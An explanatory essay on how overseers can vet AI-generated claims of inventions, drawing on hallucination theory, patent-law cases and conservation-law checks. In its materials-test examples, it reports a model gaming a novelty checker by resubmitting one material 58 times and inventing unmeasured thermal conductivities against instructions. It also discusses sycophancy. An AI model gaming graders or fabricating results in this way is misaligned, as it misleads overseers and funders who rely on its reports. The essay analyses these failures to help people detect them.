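# Vetting AI-generated claims of novel inventions and technical breakthroughs

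## What is being vetted, and why AI systems make unfounded claims

Vetting an AI-generated invention means deciding whether something an AI system has proposed, such as a device, material, drug, algorithm or proof, works and is new. Patent offices, journals and laboratories have long done this for human inventors. Cory-Wright, in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*, describes a growing bottleneck in which AI systems produce hypotheses faster than experiments, clinical trials and peer review can sort them. An unfounded proposal can also be as well written as a sound one.

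Stacking memory and logic on top of each other would save much of the energy that computer chips spend on moving data, but stacked chips overheat because the insulating layers inside them (dielectrics) conduct heat badly. *Material Discovery Bench*, a test by the company Discovered Materials, has seven language models search for a better dielectric. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 listed a diamond-like film of carbon and hydrogen, three layers thick, with the formula C₃H. The model's table gave the film a thermal conductivity of 660 watts per metre-kelvin, 33 times the minimum the test required, but the source column for that number read "never measured".

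Anyone deciding whether to spend money on that film needs to know whether it works, whether other people could make it from the description, whether it is new, and whether it matters, which here means whether a chip maker could use it. A material can meet some of these criteria and fail others. By the company's count, the seven models found over 500 new materials that passed its computed tests. The models also had to supply a recipe for making each one, and only one recipe in the whole collection was rated "plausible". An AI grader gave the ratings, using a rubric that thin-film specialists had written and calibrated, so the count is approximate. The company says it is trying to make the material with the plausible recipe. Until somebody makes a film of it, nobody can know whether a chip maker could use it.

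### Terms

A *claim* here is a statement that a specified thing works, holds or is new, precise enough that evidence could show it to be false. "This film conducts 660 watts per metre-kelvin" is a claim, but "This film could transform chip cooling" is too vague to be one. The *overseer* is the examiner, reviewer, laboratory, company or government body that must accept or refuse the claim.

Patent law has long dealt with the first three questions, and its vocabulary is useful well outside patents. *Operability* means that an invention does what its inventor claims; in US law an inoperable invention lacks "utility". *Enablement*, which European and UK lawyers call sufficiency, requires the description to let a skilled person make and use the invention without undue experimentation. Courts and patent examiners judge a claim from the standpoint of the *skilled person*, a hypothetical ordinary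 practitioner of the field, and judge its novelty against the *prior art*, which is everything already public. Whether an AI system can legally be an inventor has no bearing on whether the invention works.

An overseer can err by believing an untrue claim (*false acceptance*) or by dismissing a true one (*false rejection*). Both errors do harm. Jaszek (2025) writes in *When AI invents the impossible* that a patent office's wrongful refusal is unfair to the applicant and cannot be remedied later, while a wrongful grant gives legal rights to a misleading application, against the public interest.

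How far to trust a check depends on the *base rate*, the share of true claims among all those submitted. Suppose that one recipe in 500 works, and that a reviewer approves every recipe that works and 5% of those that don't. Out of 500 recipes, the reviewer approves one good one and about 25 bad ones, so an approved recipe has only a 4% chance of working. If half the recipes worked, a recipe approved by the same reviewer would have a 95% chance.

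### Why a model can state a falsehood with confidence

A language model is a probability distribution over text. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model until it gives high probability to the text in a huge corpus. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A good predictor should rate "sandwich" as a likely word after "tuna". But if the same predictor writes such sentences from scratch, nearly all of them will be false, because the facts of a particular lunch can't be inferred from general patterns. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

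Kalai and Vempala put a number on this. Their theorem concerns *calibrated* models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. A calibrated language model, similarly, produces pieces of information about as often as they occur in the language it learned from. The theorem also uses an old estimate due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good: the chance that the next fact drawn from some source is one not seen before is roughly the share of facts seen exactly once so far. A calibrated model must give that much probability to unseen statements. If it cannot tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, nearly all of that probability lands on falsehoods. In its simplest form, with at least 99% probability over the choice of training data:

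hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents, each with at most one fact. Imagine a million documents reporting people's lunches, in which 200,000 facts appear exactly once, with a million possible falsehoods for every true fact and a miscalibration of 0.03. The bound is 0.2 − 0.03 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 16%. With only a thousand documents the last term alone is 0.22, and the bound tells us nothing.

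The theorem is narrower than its title suggests. It covers arbitrary facts, which cannot be worked out from a rule, and gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic. It applies to calibrated models, and training after the first stage tends to reduce both hallucination and calibration. It does not explain invented references, since most publications appear in the training data many times. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of the bound becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the strength of the relationship between hallucination and the share of facts seen once varied considerably with the model and the data, so that share is a poor substitute for measuring a given model's error rate.

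That matters for a legal argument built on the theorem. In *Warranting Words*, Chin reports that facts seen once commonly make up more than 15% of large biochemical and materials databases, and infers a substantial minimum rate of fictitious output in AI-drafted patents. This is a reasonable warning about where errors will cluster, since models tend to get obscure compounds with a single published measurement wrong. But it goes too far as a forecast, because patent drafters use prompted models that have had further training and are often given the source documents.

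The theorem is hard to apply to inventions because a discovery is by definition absent from the training data, so it has to come from the same unseen statements as hallucinations. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) point out that discovery would be practically impossible under the theorem's original assumptions, where every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. They add a "frontier" of candidates that existing knowledge makes plausible but doesn't settle. If each candidate has a 50% chance of being true, a model drawing on the frontier should yield one discovery per hallucination. At 10% it should yield one discovery per nine hallucinations, and at 90% nine discoveries per hallucination, though mostly incremental ones. They also trained models to propose chemical formulas and DNA changes, and scored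 them on exact matches to results that postdated the models' knowledge. Models whose training sets had more facts that appeared only once consistently made more discoveries. The work suggests that a system tuned never to be wrong would also discover very little, but the ratios can't be used as base rates because nobody knows the true odds on the frontier of a working field.

### Why later training leaves the problem in place

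After pretraining, developers train models further, partly to reduce falsehoods. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right would average 0.3 points by guessing and none by admitting doubt, so it should always guess to maximize its score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses one point, the same guess averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so answering "I don't know" scores better.

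Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on four frontier models with 4,326 factual questions. They had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. This precaution lowered the plain accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 71% to 61%, so a developer optimizing for accuracy would reject it. With a one-point penalty for errors, the same precaution raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52. When the stated penalty was three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, which is worse than if they had never answered. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* makes the point that hallucination is not inevitable, since a model can abstain. But these were trivia questions, and a request to invent something discourages "I don't know" even more, because giving no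 answer looks like refusing to do the job.

Developers often train models on human ratings of the models' answers, which also encourages unfounded claims. *Use of AI in the patent industry*, a post on the patent-law blog IPKat, describes how raters in technical fields tend to reward the answer that sounds certain when they are unsure, with too few specialists to correct them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the same drift away from accuracy and towards confidence and fluency. A related fault is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, which researchers have measured. Jaszek remarks that almost every patent attorney eventually hears from someone with a perpetual motion machine. Such an inventor may now bring a long, encouraging technical report written by an AI.

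A model can also sometimes satisfy an automatic grader without a true result. The novelty checker in the materials test compared only the unit cell, the smallest repeating block of a crystal. In one run, Claude Fable 5 submitted a single material 58 times by describing ever larger blocks of it, and the checker counted each one as new. This happened in a test, but training with the same checker would have rewarded the model for 58 discoveries and so taught it to do the same.

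### Three kinds of failure

Unfounded claims fail in different ways, and a check that catches one sort can miss another completely.

An *honest error* is a wrong result that the system reached in the way it reports. "Honest" here describes the record and implies nothing about the system's motives. Most of the recipes in the materials test seem to be honest errors. The grader found critical flaws in 96% of those from Claude Opus 5 and in all 43 from Kimi K3, usually because the steps offered no reasonable route to the intended crystal phase. Finding such flaws takes a specialist's reading, an independent calculation or an attempt in the laboratory, since inspecting the logs would not reveal them.

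*Fabrication* is reporting a method or result that the underlying code, data or logs do not support. On another run, Claude Fable 5 made 15 submissions in a row with invented thermal conductivities, although its instructions asked for measured values and warned that the grader would recompute them. The quickest check in such a case is to ask for the raw measurements. Fabrication is harder to identify in patents because the law allows *prophetic examples*, which describe experiments that nobody has performed, as well as *working examples*, which describe experiments that somebody has. Chin cites research by Janet Freilich finding that nearly half of biotechnology patents rely heavily on prophetic examples. A missing experiment therefore does not by itself prove fabrication; the patent must also present the experiment as done. IPKat found an Australian application whose background section mentions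 the author's "last knowledge update in September 2021". A proofreader can catch a phrase like that, but invented data that look right are more dangerous.

The last kind is *a true result described as more than it is*. The mathematician Paul Erdős left over a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom indexes online. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) recounts a project that ran an AI system over 700 entries marked "open", with experts judging the output. The project counted 13 as addressed. Five of the solutions seemed to be new, but the other eight problems already had published solutions. The mathematics for those eight was correct, so rechecking it would not have revealed that the label "open" was wrong. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports ten more such finds in the same index and correctly describes them as forgotten work that had been recovered.

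A current dispute in biology raises the same issue. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that AI agents had found an enzyme system in viral DNA, with a layout reminiscent of the bacterial system behind gene editing. Its function is still unknown, so it is unclear whether the finding matters. Its novelty is also in doubt. Hunt (2026) reported the dispute in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, and according to a blog post by Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), a Copenhagen biologist says his team had studied the same enzymes for four years. That work counts as prior art only to the extent that the team had made it public, which an overseer can check.

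### Genuine breakthroughs

AI systems now produce real breakthroughs too, so disbelieving everything they propose is also a mistake. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested AI systems on 68 open problems, which its organisers chose in advance for interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem. It put every solution through *formal verification*, in which a small trusted program checks each step of a proof. A current system solved some of the problems on its own. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that in August OpenAI released results on ten open problems, all with computer-checked proofs.

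There is also evidence outside mathematics, though less of it. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes AI-designed binders, proteins made to attach to a chosen target, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that two outside laboratories tested them. Anthropic also observes that most recent discoveries have come in areas where verification is relatively fast. The shortage of confirmed results in slower fields may therefore be due as much to a lack of testing as to a lack of good ideas.

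## Stating the claim and deciding who must prove it

Before anyone tests a proposed invention, the overseer must establish exactly what the claimant is asserting and who must produce evidence first. Patent offices have written rules on both, and courts have argued over them for decades. The American, British and European rules differ mainly in how much an examiner accepts without evidence, which becomes hard to decide when a language model wrote the application.

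### The US procedure

The US Patent and Trademark Office's *Guidelines for Examination of Applications for Compliance with the Utility Requirement* (2013) give its examiners a step-by-step procedure for deciding whether an invention is useful. They don't have the force of law, and an applicant can't appeal just because an examiner departed from them, but they summarize what the courts have held.

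An examiner starts by reading the claims, which in a patent application are the numbered sentences defining what the applicant would own. The examiner must not read into a claim any result the applicant left out. The wording of a claim determines how much there is to prove. In the *Revised Interim Utility Guidelines Training Materials*, an older course for US examiners, an imaginary applicant claims a method of preventing or retarding ageing with "compound A". No known compound does this and the application has no working examples, so the examiner rejects the claim. The applicant responds with data showing that the compound, applied to the face, gives a long-lasting reduction in wrinkles. The examiner rejects the claim again, because smoother skin doesn't show that the internal organs have stopped ageing, but points out that with the same data, a claim limited to wrinkles would overcome the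 objection.

Next the examiner looks for a use that is specific, substantial and credible. A *specific* use is particular to the invention. In *In re Fisher*, a 2005 case about fragments of maize DNA, the court held that the applicant's seven uses for five fragments were too general, because they would have applied equally to any of the more than 32,000 fragments in the application. A *substantial* use offers the public a real benefit without further research to find out what the invention is good for. That excludes throwaway uses, such as using a perpetual motion machine as a paperweight. The enzyme system that Anthropic's agents found in viral DNA would probably fail this test if someone tried to patent it today, because nobody knows what it does. One qualifying use is enough, even if the applicant also lists a few implausible ones.

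When judging whether a claimed use is *credible*, USPTO examiners must treat the applicant's factual statements about it as true unless they can produce evidence that would give a skilled person a legitimate reason for doubt. An assertion is credible unless the logic behind it is seriously flawed or the facts offered for it are inconsistent with that logic. Examiners may conclude that a use is "incredible" only after weighing the evidence. Courts have upheld rejections where the use could be real only if a law of nature were false, or where it was wholly inconsistent with current knowledge. Judgments of credibility can change as knowledge does. In a number of cases before the 1980s, the authorities viewed a claimed use against cancer in humans as incredible. In 1995 the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents, pointed out in *In re Brana* that there is nothing inherently incredible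 about treating cancer with a chemical compound.

An examiner who still has doubts must build a *prima facie case*, an objection strong enough to require the applicant to respond. It must show that a skilled person would more likely than not disbelieve the claimed use; asking whether the invention works is not enough. The examiner must explain the reasoning, support the facts with documents where possible, and address all the evidence on file. If the examiner cannot make this case, the applicant prevails on that point, even without having tested the invention.

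Once the examiner has made the case, the burden shifts to the applicant, who can narrow the claim, argue, or file evidence, often as a signed declaration from an expert. The examiner then weighs the whole record again, and can keep the rejection only if the claimed use still seems more likely false than true. An opinion with no link to supporting evidence counts for little, but in practice the applicant may not need to show much. Another exercise in the *Revised Interim Utility Guidelines Training Materials* concerns a drug to prevent infection by "microbe X". The examiner objects that the microbe probably enters the body by many routes. An expert declares that it enters only through the nose and mouth, where the drug blocks it. The examiner should then withdraw the objection unless they have documents that contradict the expert.

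The applicant also doesn't have to prove that the invention works well. In *Brooktree v. Advanced Micro Devices* (1992), the Federal Circuit held that a device fails the usefulness requirement only if it is "totally incapable of achieving a useful result". A machine that works crudely, or only under some conditions, meets this requirement. So a US patent is no evidence that an invention performs as well as described.

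*In re Chilowsky* (1956) held that the amount and kind of evidence an applicant needs may vary with how well the alleged operation fits established science, but the required degree of certainty stays the same. A new door hinge needs no test data, because a skilled person can already tell from ordinary mechanics that it will probably work. An applicant claiming a cure for an incurable disease must also persuade a skilled person that it will probably work, but needs much more evidence to do so. One of the training examples is a protein whose only stated use is to cure Alzheimer's disease. The application contains 98 pages of detailed, conventional information on doses and ways of giving the protein, but no experiment showing that it does anything, so the examiner should reject it. A language model can produce 98 pages like that in minutes, and they would be just as irrelevant to whether the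 protein works.

### The UK test and the hydrino

BlackLight Power, an American company, applied for UK patents on a plasma reactor and a laser. Both depended on a form of hydrogen that the inventor, Randell Mills, called the hydrino. Its electron would sit in a lower energy state than the lowest one that standard physics allows. The patent office refused both applications and the company appealed to the High Court. Floyd (2008), in *Blacklight Power Inc v The Comptroller-General of Patents*, set out how sure the office must be before it refuses. His test can be written as a decision tree:

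1. On the material in front of the office, does the objection succeed on the balance of probabilities? For a disputed theory, this means asking whether the theory is probably wrong. If it is probably right, the application proceeds. If it is probably wrong, go to question 2.
2. Is there substantial doubt about a fact that could decide whether the invention is patentable? If not, refuse. If so, go to question 3.
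3. Is there a reasonable prospect that a full trial, with expert witnesses, would come out the other way? If so, allow the application. If not, refuse.

The prospect in question 3 must rest on credible material the office already has. Floyd distinguished it from mere optimism, and added that the more chances an applicant has had to produce evidence, the less benefit of the doubt they should get. An application for a perpetual motion machine therefore fails, even if its inventor promises a working model if given more time.

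The extra questions are there because a wrongful refusal is final, whereas a court can later revoke a patent that the office should not have granted. Floyd called the office "an imperfect tribunal of fact", since it has no expert witnesses to cross-examine. Some simple arithmetic, which is not in the judgment, shows what follows. Let *p* be the probability that the invention works, *R* the harm of wrongly refusing it and *G* the harm of wrongly granting it. Allowing the application does less expected harm when

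p × R > (1 − p) × G, that is, when p > G ÷ (G + R).

The threshold is 50% if a wrongful refusal and a wrongful grant are equally bad, and 20% if a wrongful refusal is four times as bad. Floyd gave no figure for a "reasonable prospect", but the threshold it sets is plainly below 50%.

The hearing officer, the senior official who first decided the hydrino case, had asked only question 1. He took it that a scientific theory can be called true if it meets three criteria:

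- it agrees with accepted theories, or explains the phenomena better than they do while staying consistent with any it does not displace;
- it makes testable predictions, and experiments bear them out and show rival theories to be false;
- scientists in the relevant discipline accept it.

He required the theory to be more probably true than not. Mills's theory openly contradicted accepted physics, and the officer felt unable to judge whether it explained things better. On the second criterion, he had 116 papers from BlackLight. To get as independent a view as he could, he set aside those involving Mills, which left 37. Of these, 15 contained experiments, and most of those still had some connection with BlackLight or its predecessor. The experimenters had measured the heat from electrolytic cells (vessels in which a current drives a chemical reaction) and in most cases found some excess that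 they could not easily explain, but most did not conclude that hydrinos were the cause. On the third criterion, the officer found substantially no acceptance of the theory among physicists. He refused both applications in April 2008.

According to Floyd, the officer said he could not address the first two criteria directly, so he relied heavily on the third. The IPKat's *continuing incredible adventures of Dr* (2008), which praised the decision for its clarity, oversimplified this by reporting that the theory had failed all three tests.

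At the appeal, BlackLight's barrister conceded that the theory was probably wrong on the evidence so far. The company still won, because the hearing officer had not asked whether a trial might turn out differently. Floyd did not accept that the right test would have forced the office to grant the patents, since the theory had been around for many years without evidence emerging for it. He sent the case back to the office. In June 2009, the same officer considered Floyd's question, found no reasonable prospect that the theory would prove valid, and refused the applications again, according to the UK Intellectual Property Office's *BlackLight Power Inc* (2009).

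UK examiners still use the better test, although it led to the same result. *Section 4* of the office's manual repeats it, and Starrs (2024) applied it in *BL O/0849/24* to a spacecraft thruster that expels nothing.

### Surprising inventions need a fuller description

The European Patent Office reaches similar results by examining the application's description of the invention. *T 0541/96* (2001) concerned a patent application for making unstable elements stable by fusing light nuclei into a metal electrode at low temperature. The appeal board said that European law does not exclude "revolutionary" inventions, but that the amount of information an applicant must give depends on the nature of the invention. In a familiar field, the description can leave out what a skilled person would already know. If the invention seems to contradict accepted physics, the description must be detailed enough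 to prove to someone versed in mainstream science that the invention is feasible, and must include all the data needed to carry it out.

The board reasoned that a skilled person normally fills gaps in a description from theory, but here accepted theory predicts that nothing will happen. That left only trial and error, which the board thought too much to expect. The applicant had written that fusion takes place "at the right conditions" but never defined them.

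This is an exception to the office's usual approach. xepc.eu's *CLR I E 2 Reproducibility and sufficiency of disclosure*, a copy of the office's case-law summary, gives the ordinary rule that an objection to a description as insufficient needs serious doubts, substantiated by verifiable facts. So the European office normally carries the first burden too, but a conflict with textbook physics meets that burden immediately.

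Later boards have had to decide what evidence would satisfy the stricter rule. The blog post *T 1329/07 beyond established science* (2011) reproduces a decision on an apparatus for detecting low-frequency signals that molecules supposedly emit. The applicant's examples omitted the temperature of the samples and the strength of the magnetic field. The applicant filed declarations from two people to show that the apparatus worked, but one had only processed the data, and the other's data came from the applicant's premises, presumably from the applicant's equipment. The board gave neither declaration much weight, because a skilled person would have to start from scratch with only the application.

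In the European Patent Office's *T 0294/24* (2025), on a method of cold fusion using magnetic fields, the board agreed that a skilled person could carry out every step in the claim but did not believe that fusion would result. It remarked that the applicant's explanation was speculative, which did not make it wrong but meant that the applicant needed convincing experimental evidence. For a new phenomenon, the board wanted conclusive measurements confirmed by several independent research groups. The applicant asked for permission to file more results by April 2026, but the board refused because the objection had been part of the case from the beginning.

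Mills had more success in Europe with a more modest claim. In *T 1032/97* (2000), a European Patent Office board considered his electrolytic cell "for the production of heat". The board took this to mean the ordinary heat that any current produces in such a cell. It found the claim clear and required changes to the description, which referred to "excess heat". Read that way, the claim conflicts with no physical law and needs no special proof. However, a reader may later mistake acceptance of such a claim for acceptance of the extraordinary theory that came with it. AI-written reports often exaggerate the significance of a modest result, so the overseer should record exactly which sentence the evidence supports.

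### Whether to presume an AI system's statements true

USPTO's *Legal Analysis Supporting Utility Examination Guidelines* gives two reasons for believing applicants at the outset, efficiency and deference to "an applicant's understanding of his or her invention". The second reason assumes a human inventor, who can know that a pump works from having built it and watched it run. A model's description of a pump may be based only on other descriptions, and asking the model whether the pump works will only produce more text from the same source.

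Whether presuming claims true is efficient depends on the base rate. If most claims in a field are true, the presumption saves a lot of work and lets through few mistakes. In the earlier example of 500 recipes with one that works, an unreviewed recipe has a 0.2% chance of working, so presuming it true would be absurd. One approval raises the chance to 4%, still well below the 20% threshold for an overseer who regards a wrongful refusal as four times as bad as a wrongful acceptance. If a second reviewer, equally accurate and making independent mistakes, also approves the recipe, the chance rises to about 44%, which is enough for that overseer but not for one who wants "more likely than not".

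Human applicants also have something to lose. They pay fees, and they or their experts sign declarations, in which US law punishes wilful falsehood with a fine or prison. A model faces none of this. A person still has to file the application and sign the papers, but someone who passes on a model's invented measurement in good faith has not lied, so the penalty does not apply. A declaration is therefore better evidence when the signer has first-hand knowledge of what it says. Someone who signs "I measured this film on 3 March and attach the instrument's output" can be punished for making it up, but someone who accurately signs "The system reported this value" has not lied even if the value is wrong.

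The main argument on the other side is that wrongly rejecting a claim does harm. Jaszek thinks an AI system may one day propose something sound that conflicts with present science, and regards the hydrino test as adequate until there is a better one. Overseers might also become lazy. If they could reject a claim merely because a model wrote it, they would soon stop reading such claims, and they would have rejected the solutions to open mathematical problems that later passed a computer check.

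Both sides have a point, because the word "presumption" covers several different rules, and some can be kept without the others. The rule that an objector must give reasons should stay, because it protects true claims whoever makes them and takes only the objector's time. *Chilowsky*'s rule on certainty should stay too. An AI system's claim should have to be shown to be probably true, just as a person's does, even if that takes more evidence.

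When a model reports a measurement, a test run or a literature value, the overseer should ask for the record behind it before giving it any weight. An honest claimant already has the record and can easily supply it, while fabrications will be caught. The overseer should drop the US rule that treats a reported fact as true until someone finds evidence against it. Under that rule, an examiner would have had to accept each of the thermal conductivities that Claude Fable 5 invented in the materials test, or find evidence to the contrary.

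Some rules about supporting evidence also need adjusting. USPTO examiners must accept a qualified expert's opinion if it rests on relevant, undisputed facts. If the facts came from a model, their accuracy is in question, and an expert's sound reasoning doesn't remove that doubt. The hearing officer's way of cutting 116 papers down to 15 is a better guide. A model can now write 116 supporting papers quickly, so the number of papers means nothing until the overseer has removed those that share a source with the claim. A second run of the same model, like the data collected on the applicant's own premises, may be right but doesn't show what an independent tester would find.

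Acceptance by other scientists is a poor criterion for a recent AI result. It worked against the hydrino because, as Jaszek notes, physicists had been ignoring the theory since the early 1990s. If a model produced a theory last week, physicists are silent only because they haven't read it. Jaszek expects examiners who don't follow every detail of an invention to keep relying on acceptance. For new work, that would mostly produce false rejections. An overseer who can't follow every detail would do better to pay one independent specialist to review the work.

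How much the harm of refusal matters depends on what the overseer is deciding. A refused patent is lost for good, but a laboratory that declines to make a material this year can make it next year, so it can set a higher threshold. If the next step is dangerous or hard to undo, such as giving a drug to patients, false acceptance does more harm than refusal, and the threshold should be above 50%.

### One claim under both tests

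The C₃H film that Claude Fable 5 proposed in the materials test, with its "never measured" conductivity of 660 watts per metre-kelvin, shows how much the US and UK approaches can differ. Suppose a company files a patent application on the film in both countries, using the model's text unchanged.

The company first has to decide how to word its claim, which could be "a C₃H film for carrying heat out of stacked chips" or "a C₃H film with a thermal conductivity of 660 watts per metre-kelvin". The first version is much easier to defend. The test's minimum was 20, so a film that reached only 30 would still be useful, which is enough under *Brooktree*. The second version makes the number part of the invention, so the company will have to support that number.

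Suppose the second claim is filed at the US office. Cooling stacked chips is a specific and substantial use, so the examiner only has to decide whether the claim is credible. The figure breaks no law of physics, since diamond conducts heat better than that. The examiner must presume the figure true, and the words "never measured" don't rebut that presumption, because a missing measurement isn't evidence that the figure is wrong. Unless the examiner finds another reason to doubt it, the film passes the usefulness requirement even though nobody has made it. The examiner would separately ask whether a skilled person could make the film from the recipe, but US law presumes the description true there as well.

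Suppose the examiner finds published measurements on similar films far below 660, or a calculation that puts this film near 50. That would probably make a prima facie case, and the burden would shift to the company. The company could fall back on the claim without the number, which a film at 50 would still satisfy. It could file its own calculation and explain why the published films differ. Or it could make a film and measure it.

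A UK examiner could not raise the perpetual motion objection, because the film contradicts no physical law. The examiner could still object that the description isn't good enough for a skilled person to make a film with the stated conductivity, and the balance of probabilities applies to that objection too. On question 1, the office has a conductivity figure that nobody has measured and a recipe from a test in which the grader rated only one recipe plausible. An examiner who knew this would probably conclude that the description fails. On question 2, there is substantial doubt about a deciding fact, because nobody can settle on paper whether the film will form. Question 3 is what credible material suggests that a trial would go the company's way. The application as filed contains none, only the hope that someone will make the film one day, so the office should refuse it.

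An independent calculation close to 660, together with a thin-film specialist's opinion that the recipe could work, would probably change the answer to question 3, even if the company had never made the film. So the unmeasured number stands in the US unless the examiner finds evidence against it, while in the UK the company must support it with evidence once the examiner has raised a reasoned objection.

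The UK arrangement is safer for claims written by a model because it puts the work of proof on the party that can generate claims at almost no cost. It still depends on an examiner who knows enough to object. A chip maker that isn't deciding on a patent can also use question 3 as it stands, and should start with the independent calculation, which costs far less than growing a film.

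## Screening for conflict with known physical laws

The easiest strong check on a proposed machine needs only school physics and a page of arithmetic. The overseer draws an imaginary boundary around the whole device, lists what crosses it, and checks whether the totals balance. Energy, momentum and electric charge cannot appear from nowhere, so any that the device gains must have crossed the boundary. The overseer can ignore the mechanism inside, so the check takes little longer for a 200-page AI-written proposal than for a two-page one.

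### Drawing up the accounts

The energy entering a device must equal the energy leaving it plus any increase in the energy stored inside. A perpetual motion machine, which Seymore (2011) defines as one that can run forever without external power, and so do work without consuming energy, breaks this rule because it has an energy output and no input. Overlooking an energy input can make a working device look impossible. For example, a heat pump can use 1 kW of electricity to deliver 3 kW of heat to a house because it draws the other 2 kW from the cold air outside. Overlooking stored energy can cause the opposite mistake, since a machine running on an internal battery can seem to work for hours without using any energy.

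A device can conserve energy and still be impossible, because the total entropy of a device and its surroundings never falls. Entropy measures how far energy has spread into less usable forms, and heat crossing a boundary carries entropy equal to the heat divided by the absolute temperature. Suppose someone claims a heat pump that delivers 20 kW of heat for 1 kW of electricity, with the air outside at 0 °C (273 kelvin) and the house at 20 °C (293 kelvin). The energy balances if the pump draws 19 kW from the air. But each second the air would lose 19,000 ÷ 273 = 69.6 joules per kelvin of entropy and the house would gain only 20,000 ÷ 293 = 68.3, so total entropy would fall and no such pump can exist. With an ordinary pump that delivers 3 kW of heat for 1 kW of electricity, the air loses 7.3 and the house gains 10.2. The limit at these temperatures is about 14.7 kW of heat per kilowatt of electricity.

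Conservation of charge rules out fewer inventions. A spacecraft that propelled itself by firing electrons into space would build up a positive charge. A metal sphere of one-metre radius, emitting a thousandth of an ampere, would reach about 9,000 volts in a millisecond and soon start pulling its electrons back. Ion engines, which fire positive ions, also release electrons for this reason.

Momentum is mass times velocity, and it has a direction. The total momentum inside a boundary drawn around a device changes only if something outside pushes on the device or something carries momentum across the boundary. A rocket moves forward because its exhaust leaves backwards, a car pushes on the road, and a solar sail reflects sunlight. A device with no exhaust and nothing to push on cannot start itself moving.

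### Klemz's thruster

In 2024, Starrs, at the UK patent office, refused a patent for a spacecraft thruster. Its inventor, Nicholas Klemz, appealed to the High Court, where Hacon (2025) went through the physics with him in *Nicholas Klemz v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks*.

The apparatus is a closed housing with a magnet attached. A cathode in the middle emits electrons, and an electric field pulls them outwards to the housing, which is the anode. On the way, the magnet's field bends their paths so that they swirl in a vortex. Moving charges create their own magnetic field, and Klemz thought the vortex would therefore repel the magnet and drive the whole craft forward.

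The examiner, Joanna Waldie, followed the electrons to the end of their journey:

1. If the electrons push the magnet forward, the magnet pushes the electrons backward equally hard, by Newton's third law.
2. The electrons all end up hitting the anode, which is part of the housing, and push it backward.
3. The push on the anode cancels the push on the magnet, so there is no net force on the apparatus.

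If the magnet gains five units of momentum forward, the anode gains five units backward. Klemz had said that the electrons lost momentum as they circled the axis and that the housing gained the same amount along the axis. Waldie also objected to this because momentum in one direction can't be exchanged for momentum at right angles to it.

Klemz replied that the device seems impossible only from a Newtonian viewpoint, and that it obeys Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism. He said it was not an isolated system, because charge flows in at the cathode and out at the anode, and energy leaves as waste heat and as radio waves from an antenna. But he agreed with Hacon that no external force acts on it.

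Electromagnetic fields do carry momentum, but that momentum either stays inside the boundary around the craft, where it cannot keep the craft accelerating, or leaves as radiation, which gives only a minute thrust. The flow of charge doesn't help, because a spacecraft carries its own power supply and the current only circulates inside the boundary.

Klemz's application stated that momentum was conserved and that the third law was met, with the action and reaction forces "in fact perpendicular to each other". Hacon pointed out that the third law requires them to be opposite, and that the passage dealt only with objects within the apparatus and ignored the momentum of the apparatus as a whole. A language model can easily write a paragraph like that, so the overseer should account for the momentum independently.

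The device also had a "damper" mode, in which it would slow itself down. Klemz argued that the office had raised no objection to this mode and should at least have granted a patent for it. But in space, a damper with no external force acting on it fails for the same reason as the thruster. To an observer travelling at the device's initial velocity, the device starts at rest, so braking would mean setting itself moving backwards.

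Klemz had also filmed a prototype hanging on fishing line from a bicycle stand, with a mirror on it that reflected a laser dot onto a screen. The dot crept sideways when he switched the device on but didn't return when he switched it off. If thrust had been holding the pendulum to one side, the dot should have returned. Starrs suggested other causes, such as a draught, vibration or thermal expansion. At the appeal, Klemz said stiff power cables had stopped the box from swinging back. He had not tested this, and cables stiff enough to hold the box out of place might also have pushed it there.

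Hacon dismissed the appeal. Applying the test from the hydrino case, he found "a mass of doubts" about the facts but no reasonable prospect that a trial would show the invention to be patentable. The conflict with Newton's laws and the conservation of momentum was too evident. He also counted it against Klemz that no expert backed the invention, although Klemz had emailed dozens of academics. That is weak evidence, since academics ignore many unsolicited emails, but the momentum argument is enough without it.

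### How much thrust is possible without propellant

Light carries momentum, so a craft can propel itself by shining a lamp backwards. A beam of power *P* gives a thrust of *P* ÷ *c*, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second. A perfectly directed 1 kW beam gives about 3.3 micronewtons, roughly the weight of a third of a milligram. This is the most thrust per kilowatt that a device can get from its own power supply if it expels no matter and pushes on nothing outside itself. If Klemz's thruster had sent all its energy out of the antenna in one direction, it would have produced only this much thrust.

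A claim far above that limit also conflicts with the conservation of energy. Suppose an inventor claims a constant thrust of 1 newton from 1 kW, which is 300,000 times the limit. A force *F* on a craft moving at speed *v* adds kinetic energy at the rate *F* × *v*. This exceeds the power supplied once

*v* > *P* ÷ *F* = 1,000 ÷ 1 = 1,000 metres per second.

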